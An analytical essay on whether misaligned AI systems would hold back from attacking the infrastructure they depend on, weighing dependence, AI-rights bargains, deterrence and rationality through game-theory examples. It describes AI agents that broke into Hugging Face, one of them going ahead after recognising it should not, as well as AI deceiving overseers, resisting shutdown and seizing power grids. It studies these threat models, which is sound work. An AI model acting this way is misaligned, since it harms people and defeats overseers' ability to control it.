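titotal expects a strong response to any attack that kills people. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident slowed nuclear power although its death toll was surprisingly low. titotal admits that one feeble attack might make people complacent, but thinks a series of stronger ones would not. An attack might also provoke others, since hidden AI systems would expect a crackdown and have less reason to wait.

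*Takeover Not Required* is far more pessimistic. It describes how, when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Shutting down a dangerous AI would cost far more, and experts would disagree about whether the danger was real.

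According to MIRI's essay, removing AI would also do more harm with each generation. A hospital that uses AI to save 200 lives a week instead of 100 would lose 100 more patients a week if it removed the AI. The essay predicts argument and delay while developers carry on with their work.

The historical examples on the two sides are less opposed than they look. titotal's examples are responses to disasters that had already happened, whereas Edison's blackout would have caused hardship without a prior disaster to prompt it. OpenAI also paused only after its agents broke into Hugging Face, having missed earlier signs. If people usually act only after visible harm, a first attack that does moderate damage could save them from a worse one, while a harmless failure might teach them very little.

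## How much of the optimistic case rests on a rational adversary?

The dependence argument, that a misaligned AI will avoid damaging infrastructure it needs, assumes a rational adversary, meaning an opponent that has stable goals and accurate beliefs and chooses the acts that best serve its goals. Optimists also hope that clumsy attacks will warn people in time, which depends on AI systems judging badly. It therefore matters which of their reasons for hope would still hold if the AI turned out not to be rational.

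### Where optimists assume a rational AI

In online debates about extinction, some defenders of the dependence argument openly assume that AI will be rational. They say that only a suicidal AI would wipe out the people who supply its electricity, and that superhuman AI systems will probably be rational enough to see this. They add that a suicidal AI would have to fight all the AI systems that wanted to go on existing. Some also concede that minds of roughly human ability are more likely to make poor decisions, so the most dangerous period may be when AI is about as clever as people. But AI systems would probably still need people during that period, so dependence would be least reliable as a restraint while it applied.

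In *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the blogger apxhard argues that an AI would be cautious because it could never finish listing everything it needs to survive. The list would include data centres and power, the makers of fans and cables, their suppliers, and the people who guard a cobalt mine in the Congo. The AI could therefore never be sure that a large change would spare everything it needs. apxhard concludes that an AI will learn humility whatever its goal is, and that keeping people happy will be its safest course.

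This is a good argument about what a wise AI would do, but a weaker prediction of what a real one will do. The list's length is also why an AI might get it wrong, and it may not know that anything is missing. apxhard sees part of the problem, writing that powerful systems are more likely to kill themselves by accident unless they are very conservative. Training may or may not make them that conservative. In the experiments with work contracts, models were cautious about losing money but still took on too many jobs they could not do.

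Other optimists draw on biology. Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among gelada monkeys and leave the young monkeys alone, and people protect bees because bees pollinate crops. On this view, creatures with conflicting interests usually cooperate, avoid one another or ignore one another. A more capable AI could destroy people more easily, but it could also work with them or avoid them more easily.

The animals in these examples can learn restraint through repeated encounters, without foresight, but only if they survive their mistakes. A wolf that eats a young monkey loses some good hunting and can learn from that, whereas an AI that destroyed its power supply might not survive to learn. People have also driven species extinct without intending to, by clearing the forests they lived in.

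### Bargains with an AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026) offer a more formal account of restraint in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They ask how the law could stop people and a misaligned AI from attacking each other. They consider AI systems of roughly human ability, which could do great harm but could not be sure of winning.

Their model is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, getting 5,000 instead of 3,000 or 1,000 instead of nothing. Two rational sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace.

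Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment would not help, because under today's law a misaligned AI already expects its owner to switch it off or retrain it, so it has nothing further to lose. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might then invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Because trade can go on indefinitely, it could be worth far more to both sides than a one-time victory. An AI with property would also have something a court could take away.

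This proposal might keep the peace after the dependence argument stopped working. People could sell AI systems the upkeep of the machines they run on. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to keep buying that service even if they could do the work better themselves, as long as they had more valuable uses for their computing power. This reason for peace would disappear only for an AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing in a conflict and people had nothing to offer it.

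The proposal needs a rational AI. Salib and Goldstein write that rights can have the desired effect whether or not AI systems are conscious, as long as the systems "behave rationally", following incentives that bear on their goals. They point out that people can observe behaviour directly, unlike consciousness. But people can observe it only in situations the AI has already met, so a record of keeping a thousand small contracts shows little about what the AI would do once it believed it could win a war.

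Even two rational sides can fail to make peace if each doubts the other. Once trade is possible, Salib and Goldstein explain, each side does best by doing what the other does, so both lasting trade and mutual attack are stable. Suppose lasting trade is worth an invented 6,000 to each side and the other payoffs stay the same. If one side thinks the other will attack with probability *p*, the two options are worth:

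- trade: 6,000(1 − *p*)
- attack: 5,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p*

Trade is better only if *p* is below 0.5. If lasting trade were worth 20,000, it would be better as long as *p* was below about 0.94.

Erratic AI systems could therefore undermine the bargain between people and rational ones. If people could not tell which systems might attack without good reason, they would have grounds to shut all of them down, and a rational AI that expected this would have grounds to attack first. Salib and Goldstein think that the law could help by signalling that people intend to cooperate. That might reassure a rational AI, but it would not make people less worried about erratic systems.

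Saklakov models a similar choice, in which people either trust an AI or shut it down before it can act. The result depends on the value to the AI of a confrontation minus the value of avoiding one. If this number is negative, an AI that people trust will cooperate. If it is zero or more, the only stable outcome is conflict. Saklakov assumes that the AI knows the number. If the true value were −10 but the AI estimated it at +5, people who had worked out the true value would trust the AI, and it would attack them.

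### The same dispute about nuclear weapons

Nuclear strategists have argued over the same assumption. A threat to retaliate can prevent an attack if the opponent understands the threat, believes it and wants to survive. But the opponent might reasonably doubt that a country would order nuclear retaliation that could lead to its own destruction.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a threat that leaves something to chance. A government can take steps that raise the risk of events running out of control and leading to nuclear war, without threatening to start one on purpose. The opponent may back down because neither side could be sure of stopping the escalation.

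Dependence on people gives an AI a reason for restraint that resembles Schelling's threat. If it attacked human society, engineers would die or flee and suppliers would stop sending parts. This would happen without anyone deciding to punish the AI, so dependence is a better deterrent than a nuclear arsenal in one respect, which is that the AI would have no reason to doubt anyone's resolve. People who were about to lose might also destroy machines deliberately, as retreating armies have burned their own crops. But dependence deters only an AI that notices the danger, and supply chains are easier to overlook than missiles.

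Scholars including the political scientist Robert Jervis studied how leaders misread their rivals. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who wrote that "wars usually begin when fighting nations disagree on their relative strength". They also adapt an example from the economist Christopher Blattman, in which two sides compete for resources worth 100. A war would destroy 20 of that value, and each side has a 50% chance of winning the other 80. War is therefore worth 40 to each side, so both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than 40.

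Overconfidence can remove every such division. If the AI believes it has an 80% chance of winning, it values war at 64 and will not settle for less. People who correctly put their own chance at 50% will not settle for less than 40. Together they demand 104, but there is only 100 to share. With these numbers, peace becomes impossible once the AI puts its chance above 75%. If war destroyed only 5, peace would become impossible above about 55%.

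If war would destroy more than a third of the resources, and both sides knew it, some division would be acceptable to both even if the AI was certain of winning. This supports the optimists, since a war that ruined power grids and chip factories would destroy far more than a third of what an AI could use, but only if the AI knows that. Suppose the war would destroy 60% of the resources, while the AI thinks it would destroy 5% and puts its chance of winning at 90%. The AI would then demand about 86% of the resources and people would want at least 20%, so no division would satisfy both. An AI that both overrates its strength and underrates the damage is the hardest to bargain with, and one that did not understand its own supply chain could easily make both mistakes.

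Sides that judge everything correctly can also end up fighting. As Salib and Goldstein summarise Jervis's 1978 article, rational states prefer to attack when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. In their own model, they assume that attack has the advantage between people and AI. The two kinds of preparation would also look alike, because an AI that stockpiled chips and built its own power supply might be guarding against breakdowns or preparing to do without people.

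No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some people credit rational leaders and others credit luck, and a single run of history cannot show which is right. Either way, the record is a weak guide to AI, because only about nine countries have nuclear weapons and they have had decades to build checks around the decision to use them, whereas AI companies already run thousands of agents at once and can create more in minutes.

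### Which arguments need a rational AI?

The table sorts the main optimistic arguments by what they assume about the AI.

| Argument | What the AI must be like | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on people holds the AI back | Far-sighted, steady and a good judge of its own abilities | The AI wrongly believes it can manage alone |
| Punishment or bargains hold the AI back | Rational, with something to lose | The AI overrates its chance of winning |
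| Killing everyone is very hard | Anything short of extremely powerful | Society collapses but some people survive |
| The AI has little reason to seize power | Short-sighted, or without steady goals | The AI does quick or careless damage |
| Early attacks fail and warn people | Overconfident while it is still weak | The first attack is already a disaster, or people ignore the warning |

The difficulty of killing everyone is the only part of the optimistic case that holds whether or not the AI is rational. RAND's evidence for it covers extinction, but not the collapse of the industry that AI runs on.

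The other arguments, dependence and early failures, cannot both explain why the same AI is safe at the same moment. Evidence that AI systems are more rational than people feared strengthens the argument that an AI will protect the infrastructure it depends on, but weakens the argument that early failures will provide a warning. Evidence that AI systems are incoherent has the opposite effect.

### The combined case

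An optimist can reply with one argument for AIs that plan coherently and another for those that don't. A coherent AI will see that it needs people and will wait or make a deal. An incoherent AI has no steady wish for power and could not carry out a long plan if it had one, so it will do limited damage and people will catch it. Salib and Goldstein support the second argument when they write that even a highly capable misaligned AI might be only a minimal threat if it lacked strategic reasoning, the ability to predict what others will do and plan around it. Such an AI would not expect people to switch it off, so they might do so easily.

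This combined argument is stronger than any of the arguments alone, because it does not depend on guessing which kind of AI companies will build. Its weakness is that it divides AI systems by how coherent they are, while restraint also depends on whether their beliefs are true. An AI can be coherent enough to pursue one goal steadily for years and still be so wrong about what keeps it running that its dependence on infrastructure would not stop it from doing damage.

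Strategic reasoning, as Salib and Goldstein define it, does not rule this out, because it mostly concerns other agents. As evidence that AI systems already have some of it, they cite a study in which GPT-4 did as well as people on most tests of understanding what others believe. They also cite CICERO, a system that plays the board game Diplomacy better than the average person and makes alliances it later breaks. Neither skill involves knowing how long a power transformer lasts without repair. An AI could deceive its overseers for months, take control of a power grid and only then learn that it could not replace the repair crews.

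Optimists can again answer that such abilities tend to arrive together. Salib and Goldstein count situational awareness, which includes an AI's knowledge of what it is and what it can do, as part of strategic reasoning. This answer is convincing for something as obvious as electricity, but less so for the many smaller things on apxhard's list.

In the Hugging Face attack, skilled agents kept to a plan whose main premise, about the scorer, was false. The attack is a small example of the mix of skill and error that worries critics, but it does not show that an AI would be as careless about its own survival.

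The combined case also assumes that an incoherent AI has to gain control through its own skill, which is false if a company has already put it in control of a power grid.

### How large is the gap?

Invented numbers can illustrate how well the combined case has to work. Suppose 1,000 AI systems could each do lasting damage to the industry that keeps them running, and dependence or a bargain restrains 990 of them. Each of the other ten has a 95% chance of failing or being stopped in time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. To bring the risk down to about 1%, each of the ten would need a 99.9% chance of failing or being stopped. If only one system were unrestrained, a 95% chance that it fails or is stopped would still leave a 5% risk.

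Optimists therefore need to show that AI systems become better judges of the consequences as they gain the power to wreck infrastructure, and that their judgment improves faster than their number grows. Failing that, they need to show that safeguards would catch nearly every misjudgment before it caused irreparable damage. Showing that a rational AI would hold back, or that most AI systems are sensible, is not enough.

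Critics also have a lot to show, since small errors of judgement would not lead to an attack. They have to show that much larger errors, such as mistaking a 5% chance of surviving alone for one above 30%, would persist through months of careful thought in a system strong enough to do lasting damage, and that nobody would notice in time. Each condition makes such an attack less likely for any particular AI. The critics' case is stronger the more of these systems companies run, the longer they run them, and the less closely people watch them.

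The conditions are linked, so one cannot simply multiply their probabilities. An AI that deliberated for months might correct a mistake, but people would also have more time to notice its plan. An AI that had spent years learning to run power stations would have better estimates and a better chance of succeeding. So the most dangerous point may come when an AI is just able to do lasting damage but has had little practice at operating without people.

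### Do pessimists assume a rational AI too?

Instrumental convergence, the main reason for expecting an AI to seek power, also assumes a good deal of rationality. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Power would help many kinds of AI achieve their goals.
- Many kinds of AI would therefore seek power.
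- They would seek so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He notes that many arguments that AI systems would seek power assume that an AI has goals and picks the best means to them, which may not be true. He leaves that objection aside and disputes the claim that AI systems would go as far as disempowering humanity. He points out that an AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would have no reason to take over the world.

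The assumption of a rational adversary is easiest to see in theorems that Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 about optimal policies, the best possible ways for an agent to act given what it values. Suppose an agent can settle in any one of five equally reachable states, one of which is being switched off. If the values it gives to the five states are shuffled at random, being switched off will rank highest only one time in five. In this sense, most goals favour staying on. But the theorems describe an agent that has found its best policy, and an agent that plans badly might let people switch it off when staying on would have served it better.

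Thorstad has two other objections to this way of counting. Developers could replace the single state of being switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland. If a clever agent would see through the trick, counting options is a poor guide to what it would do. He also argues that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about the values training would produce. A person who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her could not easily have had those two values swapped, and he thinks the same could be true of an AI with reasonably good training.

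Some writers argue that we should expect advanced AI to become rational even if it does not start that way. If an AI preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader could charge it a cent for each swap and keep leading it round the circle until it noticed the loss and changed its preferences. *Absolutist AI* (2023) summarises arguments of this kind and calls their status unclear, since researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise expected value.

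*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that for a large class of goals, no agent can work out the perfectly consistent choice in a reasonable amount of time, so even a very advanced AI would have to approximate. This weakens the picture of an AI that calculates its way to world domination. It also weakens the dependence argument, because an AI that approximates can misjudge its chance of surviving alone.

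Neither the argument that AI might seize power nor the argument that its dependence on infrastructure would restrain it requires a perfectly rational AI. An AI with rough judgement could still see that money and computers are useful and that data centres need electricity. But a takeover would require success at many difficult steps, while dependence has to restrain an AI at every opportunity it gets to do lasting damage. Occasional bad judgement therefore makes a successful planned takeover less likely and a self-destructive blunder more likely, so someone who argues that AI is too erratic to seize power cannot also rely on it to protect its own supply lines.

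Thorstad's example of the bank suggests a kind of restraint that does not depend on self-interest. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. An AI that truly cared about people would spare them even if it had badly misjudged its supply of chips. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how an AI would act, and at least one of the Hugging Face attackers went ahead after recognising that it should not.

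*Absolutist AI* considers training an AI to obey absolute constraints, which are rules it will not break whatever it stands to gain. One worry is that a more capable AI would come to see such rules as irrational and drop them. The paper replies that the usual arguments for this assume training that rewards only the value of outcomes, whereas developers could train an AI to respect the rules themselves. If it held, a rule against killing people would restrain even an AI that misunderstood its whole supply chain. It would do less to prevent accidents, because an AI could black out a region without knowing that this would kill people.
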